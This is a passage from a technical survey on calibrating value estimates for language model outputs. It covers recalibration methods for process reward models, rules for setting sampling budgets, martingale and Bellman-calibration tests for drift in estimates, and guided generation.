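| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

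The AIME improvements are less impressive than they look, because an estimator that always predicted failure would have matched, beaten or come very close to the repaired scores for the first five models in the table. Its ECE would equal the model's success rate, which was between 0.4 and 9 percent for those five. The MATH500 figures are harder to achieve this way, because most of the models solved between 47 and 80 percent of those problems.

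Estimates for individual prefixes still had considerable error. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the mean squared difference between estimates and measured success rates fell from 0.148 to 0.083. Noise from measuring with eight rollouts can explain at most 0.031 of the remaining 0.083, so the typical estimate was still off by more than 0.2.

Simpler corrections apply one fixed function to every score. Temperature scaling makes all scores more or less extreme, isotonic regression fits an increasing curve, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. These methods helped with weak models whose scores were consistently too high, but usually failed on AIME. A curve fitted to MATH problems assigns the same success rate to every prefix that scores 0.9, even though such prefixes may succeed much less often on AIME. Fine-tuning can use other features of the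 text to distinguish prefixes with the same score.

Fitting the 50th percentile, like training on absolute error, gives the median rather than the average judgment. If the scorer cannot distinguish three equally common prefixes with success rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.8, the median rate is 0.1, but the calibrated estimate is the mean rate, 0.3.

### Ranking and sampling budgets

Park and colleagues point out that a program doesn't need calibrated values if it only has to rank candidates. Applying the same increasing function to every exact value changes the calibration but not the order. In the two-token example, squaring the values turns 0.8 and 0.4 into 0.64 and 0.16, and A still ranks higher.

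In one set of results, the better-calibrated of two scorers was worse at selecting answers. Choosing the best of 64 answers with the poorly calibrated Qwen scorer raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500 from 75.6 to 86.4 percent. ReasonEval-7B was initially better calibrated, but choosing by its scores lowered accuracy to 62.8 percent.

A program needs the actual probability when it decides how many answers to sample. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, all N samples fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To have at least one success with probability C, the program needs (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − C, or

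N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. The rule guarantees that a correct answer exists among the samples, not that the program will pick it.

Suppose C is 0.95. An estimate of 0.8 gives 1.86, so the program draws two samples. If the true probability is 0.5, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 75 percent. The program needed five samples, which would raise that chance to 97 percent. The reverse mistake, estimating 0.5 when the truth is 0.8, only wastes three samples.

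Even a calibrated estimate can set the budget too low for some prefixes. Suppose the program has to finish prefixes A and B from the two-token example, which are equally common. Using the exact values, it draws two samples after A and six after B, an average of four, and at least one sample succeeds 95.7 percent of the time. Using the constant estimate of 0.6, it draws four samples after each prefix, and the success rate falls to 93.4 percent. The two extra samples after A raise the success rate by less than the two missing samples after B lower it.

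Park and colleagues therefore use the 10th percentile in the rule instead of the average. They prove that, for new problems drawn from the same distribution as the calibration data, this keeps the chance of at least one success above C(1 − β̃), where β̃ is a little more than 0.1. Noise in the rollouts makes the estimate even more conservative. For example, if every prefix had a success rate of exactly 0.5, the 10th percentile of rates measured with eight rollouts would be 0.25.

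They tested the rule with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 samples, choosing among the samples with the original Qwen scores.

| Model and problems | One sample | 64 samples | Original scores set the budget | Repaired scores set the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH500 | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% with 1.0 samples | 46.2% with 41 samples |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% with 1.0 samples | 85.7% with 20 samples |
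| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, AIME | 14.1% | 26.7% | 14.3% with 1.2 samples | 18.0% with 62 samples |

The original scores almost always led to a budget of a single sample. At C = 0.99, this happens only when the estimate is at least 0.99, and the average budget implies that at least 96 percent of MATH500 prompts received such an estimate before the model had written anything. A high score makes sense for a step checker, since an empty solution contains no wrong steps, but it is useless as a forecast for a model that solves 23 percent of the problems.

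The repaired scores saved many samples on MATH500 with little loss of accuracy. They used about four times as many samples on the hardest of the five difficulty levels as on the easiest, so the repaired estimates distinguished between problems. On AIME they saved almost nothing, because any estimate below about 0.07 results in the maximum of 64 samples. The drop from 26.7 to 18.0 percent is surprising given the nearly identical budgets, but the benchmark has only 60 problems. Also, the 26.7 percent comes from one set of 64 samples, while the 18.0 percent is an average over 100 trials.

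The same rule can set the width of a beam search, which is the number of top-scoring partial solutions it keeps. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, a search that adjusted its width reached 84.6 percent accuracy, compared with 82.8 percent for the full search, and used a third of the computation. Park and colleagues ran each search only once, so the gain in accuracy may be noise.

### Forecasting a range of success rates

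Quantile regression fits each percentile separately, so its 80th percentile can come out below its 70th. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another in the way that moves values the least overall. When the values are single numbers, this means matching lowest to lowest and so on up to the highest, so the resulting map gives the target distribution's percentiles in order.

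Ma and colleagues train a network to produce such a map for each prefix from the scorer's internal features. They build the map as the slope of a convex function. That slope never decreases, so the percentiles cannot cross. The network can return any percentile without retraining. They average over the percentiles to get a single estimate, the mean success rate.

They repeated Park and colleagues' test with three scorers. The table shows the average change in ECE relative to the original scores across the same six language models.

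| Scorer and problems | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | −47.1% | −69.5% |
| Qwen, AIME | −25.2% | −51.6% |
| ReasonEval, MATH500 | −22.7% | −25.7% |
| ReasonEval, AIME | −19.5% | −32.5% |
| Math-Shepherd, MATH500 | +1.2% | −9.0% |
| Math-Shepherd, AIME | +56.3% | +48.4% |

Optimal transport did better in every row, but part of its lead may come from the choice of estimate. Ma and colleagues used the mean for optimal transport and the median for quantile regression, and ECE compares estimates with means. Their MATH500 figures also include the problems they used for training. The AIME figures don't, and they show a large remaining error: with the Qwen scorer, ECE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.42. (Park and colleagues report 0.51 before any repair for the same scorer and model, so only comparisons within each paper are safe.)

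Recalibration can make a scorer's calibration worse, as it did for Math-Shepherd. Its original AIME scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an ECE of 0.22, and recalibrating them with optimal transport raised this to 0.55. Ma and colleagues say that their method depends on how well the original scorer ranks prefixes and is sensitive to a change in the problems. Recalibrating on problems that a model usually solves can easily make the scorer overestimate the model's chance of success on problems that it usually fails.

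A full distribution of success rates also improves the budget rule. The program can average the chance of at least one success over all the percentiles, instead of using a single estimate, and then choose the smallest N that reaches C. Suppose it cannot distinguish A from B, and the success rate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. Four samples give an average chance of 93.4 percent, so the program draws a fifth, which raises the average to 96.1 percent. With this method and the Qwen scorer, the two strongest language models came close to their best MATH500 accuracy using about a tenth of the maximum budget.

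### Separating two sources of error

An estimate can be wrong because the scorer learned badly or because it learned about a different model. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, write this as a sum. If the scorer trained on rollouts from model 1 but model 2 will finish the text, then

V̂ − V₂ = (V̂ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂),

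where V₁ and V₂ are the exact values for the two models. More training data from model 1 can shrink only the first term. If model 1 is stronger, the second term is positive, and even a perfect forecast for model 1 overestimates model 2's chances.

Their method, BayesianPRM, addresses the two terms separately. It attaches 20 small prediction heads to one network and trains them all to forecast success. A second network then learns from held-out rollouts how to weight the heads for each prefix, favoring those whose forecasts assign a higher probability to the observed number of successes.

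The method's last step corrects for overestimation by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that head's estimate. If one head's estimate is 0.1 lower than another's, its weight relative to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4. If three heads had equal weights before this step and gave estimates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the combined estimate would fall from 0.80 to 0.71.

Qiao and colleagues tested BayesianPRM on four benchmarks that combine images and text, with 1,000 prefixes from each and 16 rollouts per prefix. Compared with a standard process reward model, it lowered the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186 and the average squared error from 0.209 to 0.173. The method from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, which forecasts a distribution of success rates, had an ECE of 0.286. It accounts for noise in model 1's rollouts but not for the difference between model 1 and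 model 2.

Another experiment used held-out rollouts from the same model that would finish the test prefixes. BayesianPRM had an ECE of 0.126, down from 0.186 in the main test, while Qiao and colleagues' own version of quantile regression had an ECE of 0.187. BayesianPRM's improvement suggests that rollouts from the model that will finish the prefixes help a lot, whatever method uses them.

The downward shift is cruder because it would make a calibrated estimator too pessimistic whenever its heads disagreed. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it works best when most errors are overestimates. Average accuracy when picking the best of 16 answers rose modestly, from 55.0 to 56.5 percent.

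### Agents that forecast their own success

A language model can also state its own forecast. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this while it carried out tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step, the model chose an action and rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed. Training used six attempts per task and rewarded each stated confidence c with 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if that attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. All four versions of the training also included a term that affected the spread of the forecasts.

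ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. The success rate stayed at about 20 percent, so the model did not improve its calibration by changing how often it succeeded. Training that rewarded only the correct answer format left the ECE at 0.43.

Hathidara attributes much of the drop to learning the base rate. About 5 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. The untrained model's confidence averaged 48 percent, and training lowered this to between 8 and 16 percent. A constant forecast at the base rate would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.05, as good as the trained model's. Over the first three steps, where long failures carry no extra weight, the trained model did slightly better than a constant forecast, with Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157 compared with about 0.15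 to 0.16.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference in a separate experiment on recorded attempts at WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Six training rewards, including the Brier score, log loss, absolute error and a reward for ranking alone, produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, with overlapping margins of error, compared with 0.50 for the untrained model. AUROC measures only the order of the forecasts, so these results are consistent with the theory of proper scoring rules. Absolute error could still push forecasts toward 0 and 1 without changing their order much. The recordings also included only about 20 steps from successful attempts, too few to detect small differences.

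AUROC can be high because the model's confidence is higher on easy tasks, because it is higher on attempts that are going better, or because it falls as an attempt gets longer. Hathidara separates these causes by computing AUROC in several ways. The pooled AUROC compares all steps with one another. The between-task version gives every step the average confidence for its task, so only differences between tasks count. The within-task version compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, and a stricter form compares them only at the same step.

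| AUROC in ALFWorld | Before training | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| All steps, pooled | 0.74 | 0.74–0.80 |
| All steps, using only the step number | 0.82 | 0.83–0.85 |
| First three steps, pooled | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| First three steps, between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| First three steps, within a task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Over whole attempts, the step number alone predicted success better than the model's stated confidence did, because long attempts usually fail. Over the first three steps, the step number was no better than guessing, so the trained model's improvement there reflects a real ability to predict outcomes. This was mostly an ability to predict, at the first step, which tasks it was likely to fail. Training did not measurably improve its ability to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

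Some of that limit is unavoidable. Before the first action, the exact value is the same for all attempts at a task, so even a perfect forecaster would have a within-task AUROC of 0.5. After the first token in the two-token example, the exact values reach an AUROC of only 0.71. The within-task comparison also relied on few tasks, since only 7 to 13 had both successes and failures before and after training. Rollouts from the early steps would show how much better a forecaster could do.

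Estimates that only distinguish hard tasks from easy ones are enough for deciding how many answers to sample or when to ask a person for help. Guided generation compares continuations of the same prompt, so it needs estimates that distinguish better continuations from worse ones. An estimator based only on the exact difficulty of each prompt could be calibrated and have a high pooled AUROC, but it couldn't guide generation because it would give every continuation of a prompt the same value.

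Hathidara found some within-task improvement in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. Across tasks with both successful and failed attempts, AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over whole attempts. Training also made the model state its confidence slightly more often, and a control experiment did not show whether the early gain came from this or from the calibration reward.

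## Checking successive estimates against one another

Testing estimates against final judgments requires completed outputs, and all the prefixes of an output share one verdict. Testers can compare successive estimates even in unfinished outputs, because only the comparison at the last token needs a verdict. If the estimates are a martingale, their changes along an output are also uncorrelated, so a long output can provide much more evidence about drift than about calibration.

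### Why a predictable change is a fault

A forecaster who expects an estimate to rise should raise it immediately. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) make the same point about a reasoner who follows Bayes's rule in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. If such a reasoner could predict whether the next piece of information would raise or lower an estimate, it would already have adjusted the estimate.

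The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a rule for rational belief, the reflection principle, in his essay *Belief and the Will*. Supposing that your later probability for an event E will be r, your probability for it now should also be r:

P_now( E | P_later(E) = r ) = r.

Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale property, because today's probability then equals the average of tomorrow's.

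The principle assumes that the later opinion is better. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. Someone in that position should not adopt the later belief early. According to Spohn (2023), philosophers now generally accept that reflection holds only under restrictions. It fails for the filler-token estimator, whose return to 0.6 is predictable even though the later estimate is the faulty one. A tester can see from drift that two estimates disagree, but not which one to correct.

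A forecaster with limited computation may also be unable to predict its later estimate. Christiano and colleagues study hypothetical algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments they receive. One of their examples is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before any digit is computed, the sensible estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. That digit was always 5, but an algorithm that had not calculated it could not have predicted the increase.

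Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker requirement, that errors should be unpredictable from specified quantities. If Y is the true value, f the estimate and X one of those quantities, then (Y − f) · X should average zero over a known range of problems. Even this can be too demanding. In a case study on products of correlated normal variables, they prove that computing a linear estimator with this property is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula, a problem for which nobody has an efficient method.

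The same difficulty arises with text. Suppose a prefix ends with a proposed product of two ten-digit numbers, and the base model will then check the multiplication without changing its answer, so the exact value is already 0 or 1. An estimator that cannot multiply such numbers in one pass might reasonably give 0.6, if 60 percent of such answers are right, and then move toward the truth as the model writes out its check. This violates the prefix-level martingale condition at every such prefix, though the score-level condition can still hold. Violations of the score-level condition are harder to excuse, because the current estimate alone is enough to predict how the estimate will change.

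### Regressing changes on earlier estimates

The simplest test fits a line that predicts each change from the current estimate:

V̂(xₜ₊₁) − V̂(xₜ) = a + b · V̂(xₜ) + error.

Without drift, a and b are both zero. For the overconfident estimator in the two-token example, the change at the verdict averages −0.1 after A, where the estimate is 0.9, and +0.1 after B, where it is 0.3. The slope b is therefore −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. A negative slope means high estimates tend to fall and low ones to rise.

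Foster and Stine include several earlier estimates in the regression, and these can reveal more than the current estimate alone. In the comma-and-dash case, the current score alone does not help predict the change at the verdict, but the last two scores together predict the average change exactly: −0.6 − (current score) + 2 × (previous score).

This test takes almost no extra work if the estimates are already recorded, but a straight line can miss a curved pattern. Suppose estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are equally common, and the next changes average +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. Then the fitted intercept a and slope b are both zero, even though the estimates drift. Significance tests can also mislead, because estimates often change most near the end. Foster and Stine simulated 250 forecast sequences without drift, and ordinary regressions of each change on the previous four falsely indicated a pattern.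 The false signal disappeared when they predicted each change using a regression fitted only to the changes before it.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the one-estimate regression to opinions that language models expressed while reasoning. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, considered forecasting questions, arguments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope b. If the slope is 0.1 and one belief starts 0.5 above another, the gap grows by 0.05 on average in the next step.

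With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, system prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. A system prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, 12 of 18 slopes were negative and none was statistically significant.

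He and colleagues call the positive slopes belief entrenchment, meaning that the models update in favor of what they already believe. But a positive slope can also arise because the early beliefs were too cautious, or because the model that rated them scored them as more cautious than they were. For example, an estimator might give 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B, then give the correct values, 0.8 and 0.4, after a filler token. Its slope is +1, even though the later estimates are more accurate.

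Real outcomes can help separate these explanations. In forecasting, the setups with slopes farther from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, which supports the entrenchment account. He and colleagues did not establish such a relationship for paper reviews. Random errors in the ratings are unlikely to have caused the positive slopes, because an accidentally high rating tends to be followed by a lower one, which makes the slope more negative.

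### Total movement

Another test adds up the squared changes from the first estimate to the verdict. Changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so their squares add up to the variance of the outcome. If a pass-or-fail forecast starts at p, then

E[ Σ (V̂(xₜ₊₁) − V̂(xₜ))² ] = p(1 − p).

In the two-token example, p is 0.6 and the total should average 0.24.

| Estimator | Movement at the first token | Movement at the verdict | Total |
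|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The constant estimator has the right total because all of its movement happens at the verdict. The timing of the movement, unlike the total, shows how early information enters the estimates.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, extend the result to any stretch of a forecast sequence. They measure the uncertainty in an estimate v as v(1 − v) and prove that expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever process produces the information. For a single change from v to v′, the difference between the two is

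movement − fall in uncertainty = (2v − 1)(v − v′).

This is positive when the estimate moves toward 0.5 and negative when it moves away. For the overconfident estimator, it averages 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 after A and (−0.4) × (−0.1) = 0.04 after B. Their mean, 0.06, is the excess in the table.

The movement test misses any drift that starts at v = 0.5, because the difference there is always zero. An estimator that always moves from 0.5 to 0.75 would therefore pass. The test also can't detect any average drift that the regression would miss, because if a and b are zero over the same steps, the average excess movement is zero too.

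The test's advantage is that it produces a single number that means the same thing however often the estimates were recorded. A ratio of 1.2 means the estimates moved 20 percent more than the information justified. The average ratio was 1.2 for more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Augenblick and Rabin also found in simulations that the test detected four common biases, including overreaction to news and neglect of earlier evidence, better than a check for correlation between successive changes did.

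Foster and Stine used the movement test on forecasts of basketball games. They started each forecast at 0.5 by labeling the two teams at random, so total movement should have averaged 0.25. A simple model predicted the winner from the home team's identity and the score difference. It ignored the time left, so it treated a five-point lead in the first quarter like one with ten seconds to play. Over 1,161 test games, its total movement averaged 0.437. A model that accounted for the time left averaged 0.377, which was still too high.

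Small fluctuations add up over a long output. If an estimate goes up or down by 0.02 at each of 10,000 tokens, its total movement (the sum of its squared changes) is 4, which is 16 times the average allowed for a forecast that starts at 0.5. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian forecast starting at 0.5 will exceed a total of 2.69 at most 5 percent of the time, so even one such output would be suspicious. No similar test can reject an estimate for moving too little on a single output, because the exact value can climb to 1 in tiny steps if a fatal error is possible but unlikely at every token and none appears.

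Testers otherwise need many outputs. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the standard statistical test only if the data contain total movement of at least 3, which takes about 13 outputs in the two-token example. Detecting the overconfident estimator takes about 80 outputs, the point at which its average excess of 0.06 reaches two standard errors. For graded judgments, the variance of the final judgments replaces p(1 − p).

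Too much movement in one part of an output can offset too little in another. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used option prices to infer market forecasts of the S&P 500 stock index. The forecasts moved too much months before the outcome, but in the last two weeks their movement was equal to or less than the fall in uncertainty. Testers can look for a similar pattern in text by computing movement separately at different distances from the start of the output.

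### Bellman calibration

Grouping prefixes by their estimates removes the assumption of a straight line. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call an estimator v̂ Bellman calibrated if

v̂(S) = E[ R + γ · v̂(S′) | v̂(S) ],

where S is the current state, S′ the next state, R the reward received in between and γ a discount that reduces the weight of later rewards. The name refers to the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose equation requires the same equality in every state separately. Text with a single judgment at the end has no discount, so γ is 1 and Bellman calibration is the score-level martingale condition.

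A tester can check it by sorting prefixes into bins and comparing the average estimate in each bin with the average estimate one token later. This detects the curved pattern that the regression missed.

Squaring the changes between successive estimates would count sampling noise as error, as squaring does in tests against rollouts. Van der Laan and Kallus avoid this by multiplying each observed change by the change they predict from other cases with similar estimates. If the estimates do not drift systematically, these products average zero.

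The test requires little extra computation. It can also use text from another language model, if the tester weights each next token by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. These weights are easy to compute if both models' token probabilities are available. Van der Laan and Kallus combine such weights with a learned prediction of the next value, and their result is right on average if either the weights or the prediction is correct.

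Bellman calibration uses only the current estimate, so it misses drift that depends on the estimator's history, as in the comma-and-dash case. The constant estimator also satisfies Bellman calibration.

### Branching at a fixed prefix

To test the prefix-level condition, the tester samples several next tokens from the base model, appends each one separately to the same prefix, and runs the estimator on each result. The average of the new estimates should match the estimate for the original prefix. If the new estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of a hundred samples has a standard error of 0.01.

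Because a language model gives the probability of every token, the tester can also calculate most of the average directly. If the most likely tokens have a combined probability of 99 percent, the rest can add at most 0.01 to the average, since estimates lie between 0 and 1.

Measuring drift across many prefixes takes only two independent samples at each. With a and a′ as the sampled tokens,

E[ (V̂(xa) − V̂(x)) · (V̂(xa′) − V̂(x)) ] = (average change at x)².

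Opposite drifts at different prefixes cannot cancel here, because the right side is never negative.

This check needs an extra estimator pass for every branch. At 20 branches per token, a 10,000-token output would need 200,000 passes, so a tester would normally check only a sample of positions. Each branch still takes much less compute than a rollout, because the base model writes one token rather than the rest of the output.

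The table compares the tests on four faulty estimators, using true verdicts for completed outputs.

| Estimator | Regression on the last two estimates | Total movement (should be 0.24) | Bellman calibration | Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | passes | 0.24 | passes | fails at the verdict |
| Overconfident | fails | 0.30 | fails | fails at the verdict |
| Returns to 0.6 after a filler | fails | 0.32 | fails | fails at the filler and the verdict |
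| Comma and dash | fails | 0.24 | passes | fails at the verdict after a dash |

Branching is the only check that catches the constant estimator, and it does so only where the next token completes the output. At earlier prefixes, any estimator that is exact for some other judge will pass. Branching can also miss a drift that is too small to measure at one token but builds up over a long output. A tester can find this drift by letting the base model write 200 tokens several times and comparing the average estimate at the end with the one at the beginning.

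Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar multi-step test on a language model's own answer probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in view. After each answer, the researchers computed the model's exact probabilities for the options and averaged them over many independent runs. The averages drifted for about the first five answers, then leveled off.

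Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale, since opposite drifts in different runs could cancel out. They greatly reduced the early drift by putting five ordinary sampled answers into the prompt. Fine-tuning with a loss that penalizes drift also reduced it, without lowering accuracy. These probabilities forecast the model's own next answer, so they can be consistent even when the answer is wrong.

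### Two ways to remove drift

Foster and Stine's martingale filter adjusts a sequence of forecasts after the fact. It starts from a collection of sequences of equal length and separates each forecast into pieces of news. The news at step s, written Q_s, is the part of that step's forecast that a linear combination of the earlier forecasts cannot predict, rescaled to have a variance of 1. Leaving aside the starting average, each forecast is then a weighted sum,

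Ŷₜ = rₜ₁Q₁ + rₜ₂Q₂ + … + rₜₜQₜ.

A drifting forecaster may give the same news a high weight at one step and a low weight at the next. The filter replaces these with a single weight, their average over all steps from the arrival of the news onward. The filtered forecast then changes only in response to fresh news.

In the filler-token example, the first token shifts the estimate by 0.2 before the filler and by 0 after it. The filter replaces both shifts with 0.1, so the estimate is 0.7 after A and 0.5 after B, and it doesn't change at the filler. Total movement falls from 0.32 to 0.22. The squared distance from the exact values, summed over the two positions, falls from 0.04 to 0.02. But the filter has replaced the correct estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 with wrong ones, and outcome calibration no longer holds.

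Foster and Stine prove that the filter never increases the expected squared error summed over all steps. Because the forecasts at every step are for the same outcome, varying the weight given to a piece of news from step to step can only add to the error. For the better basketball model, filtering reduced total movement from 0.377 to 0.253 and mean squared error from 0.1598 to 0.1589. The theorem does not guarantee a reduction in movement, and the filter sometimes produced forecasts outside the range from 0 to 1. All the games had the same length and recording times, so applying the filter to outputs of different lengths would require another way to match their steps.

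Van der Laan and Kallus instead correct each estimate with a function of its original value, in a procedure called iterated Bellman calibration. In the version for text with a single final judgment, the designer first sorts prefixes into bins by their original estimates. For each bin, the designer averages the estimates one token later, using the verdict instead of an estimate if the output is complete, and assigns that average to every prefix in the bin. Repeating this step with the new estimates but the same bins carries the corrections back to earlier prefixes. For the overconfident estimator, one round changes 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.4 and leaves the starting estimate at 0.6.

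The designer can also fit a nondecreasing curve, which chooses the groups automatically. Van der Laan and Kallus recommend choosing the groups this way once and then keeping them fixed, because their accuracy guarantee requires fixed groups. For ordinary bins, their theory suggests using roughly the cube root of the number of observations, or about 100 bins for a million observations.

They also prove a bound on how far the estimates can be from the exact values:

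value error ≤ (√C / (1 − γ)) × (Bellman calibration error + lost information).

Value error here is the root mean square distance from the exact values. Lost information is the same distance for the best estimator that uses only the original score. C measures how far the process moves away from the states in the test data, and equals 1 if the distribution of states stays the same. As with the Brier score, recalibration can reduce the calibration error but not the lost information.

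The bound becomes infinite when γ is 1, so it gives no guarantee for text judged only at the end. A smaller γ would change the quantity being estimated. With γ at 0.99 per token, a judgment 1,000 tokens away would count for less than one ten-thousandth of its full weight.

In the filler-token case, which lacks that guarantee, iterated Bellman calibration changes the correct 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6 as well, leaving the constant estimator, just as TD(0) training does. Recalibrating against verdicts would have kept 0.8 and 0.4, and is safer whenever enough verdicts are available.

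In an experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, van der Laan and Kallus recalibrated a trained value network for 11 control policies. Bellman calibration error fell by 21 to 23 percent, depending on how they measured it. The error in the policies' estimated values fell by only 2 percent, so the estimates became more consistent with one another but hardly more accurate.

### Drift as a guide to good reasoning

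The branching test measures one part of a general formula, the Doob decomposition. It separates any sequence of estimates X₀, X₁, … into its starting value, a running total of expected changes and a running total of surprises:

Xₙ = X₀ + Aₙ + Mₙ, where Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁ = E[ Xₙ − Xₙ₋₁ | everything known at step n − 1 ].

A is the drift and M is a martingale. After token A, the overconfident estimate of 0.9 has an expected change of −0.1. Approval raises the estimate by 0.1, which is a drift of −0.1 plus a surprise of +0.2. Rejection lowers it by 0.9, which is a drift of −0.1 plus a surprise of −0.8. Exact values have no drift while the base model writes the text, but guidance can create drift by favoring better tokens.

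Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Martingale Foresight Sampling*, seek out upward drift. MFS keeps up to eight partial solutions and samples eight possible continuations of each. It measures the quality of a step by the probability that the language model assigns to its own simulated continuation, and is most likely to select the steps that raise this quality the most. MFS drops paths that fall far behind the best one and stops searching when no candidate improves quality by more than a tiny threshold. It then completes the surviving paths and chooses the final answer by a vote among their answers.

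This quality measure is the model's confidence in its own text, not a forecast of whether the answer will be correct. It may rise predictably because the later part of a solution is easier to predict, even if the solution is wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well this confidence is calibrated.

If the value estimates were exact, the expected change in value before the base model chooses a token would be zero on every path, good or bad. The value can still change once a token is chosen. In the two-token example, it rises by 0.2 for A and falls by 0.2 for B. The MFS score depends on the chosen step, so with exact values it would measure the gain from that choice rather than any trend in the path.

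Ranking by gains works for continuations of the same prefix, since subtracting the same starting value from each leaves their order unchanged. It can mislead when candidates come from different prefixes, as they do in MFS. A step from 0.3 to 0.5 gains more than a step from 0.8 to 0.9, but the solution at 0.9 is much more likely to succeed.

The stopping rule has a similar problem. Li and colleagues argue that once quality behaves like a martingale, it has probably reached a plateau. But exact values are a martingale from the first token, when all the important choices may lie ahead. It may still be useful to stop when the sampled candidates aren't improving, but the martingale property doesn't justify doing so.

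As evidence for their account, Li and colleagues compare correct and incorrect reasoning paths by Llama 3.1 8B on ReClor, a test of logical reading. The average expected gain, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.458 for correct paths and −1.027 for incorrect ones. The average for correct paths was higher but still negative, which does not fit the description of good reasoning as a process that tends to rise.

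Exact values would also show a trend if outputs were sorted by their final verdict. In the two-token example, the average value rises from 0.6 to 0.67 to 1 for approved outputs and falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0 for rejected ones. Nobody could use these trends during generation, because the verdict is not yet known.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 60.2 percent on six reasoning benchmarks, compared with 59.5 percent for φ-Decoding, an earlier method that also simulates continuations, and 44.9 percent for a single ordinary answer. It used 32 percent less computation than φ-Decoding, but about 33 times as much as the single answer.

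The main comparison omits an ordinary majority vote with the same amount of computation, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain over a single answer came from the search. When Li and colleagues replaced only the step score with φ-Decoding's, accuracy on MATH-500's 500 problems fell from 38.2 to 37.2 percent, well within sampling error, while computation rose by about half.

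## Guiding generation with imperfect estimates

Drift in value estimates matters only if it changes the text a program produces with them. Some programs search for the single highest-scoring output. Others sample, to make good outputs more common while keeping the variety of the base model's writing. Violating the prefix-level martingale condition can seriously harm sampling or have no effect on it.

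### Exact values give the right proportions

Suppose the tilt is 1 for approved outputs and 0 for rejected ones. The guided model should then write only approved outputs, in the same proportions as the base model writes them. In the two-token example, two-thirds of the approved outputs start with A, so two-thirds of the guided outputs should too.

The guided model can achieve this one token at a time, by choosing token a after prefix x with probability p(a | x) · V(xa) / V(x), where V is the exact value. To see why, follow one output y through its n steps, counting the end symbol as the last. Write x₀ for the prompt and xₜ for the prefix after t steps. The probabilities of the steps multiply to

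p(y) × V(x₁)/V(x₀) × V(x₂)/V(x₁) × … × J(y)/V(xₙ₋₁) = p(y) · J(y) / V(x₀).

Each intermediate value appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, which is called telescoping. Since V(x₀) is the same for every output, all approved outputs become more likely by the same factor, and the probability of rejected outputs falls to zero. When guidance includes a penalty for leaving the base model, the average tilt of a prefix replaces V, and the derivation is otherwise the same.

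### What an estimate changes

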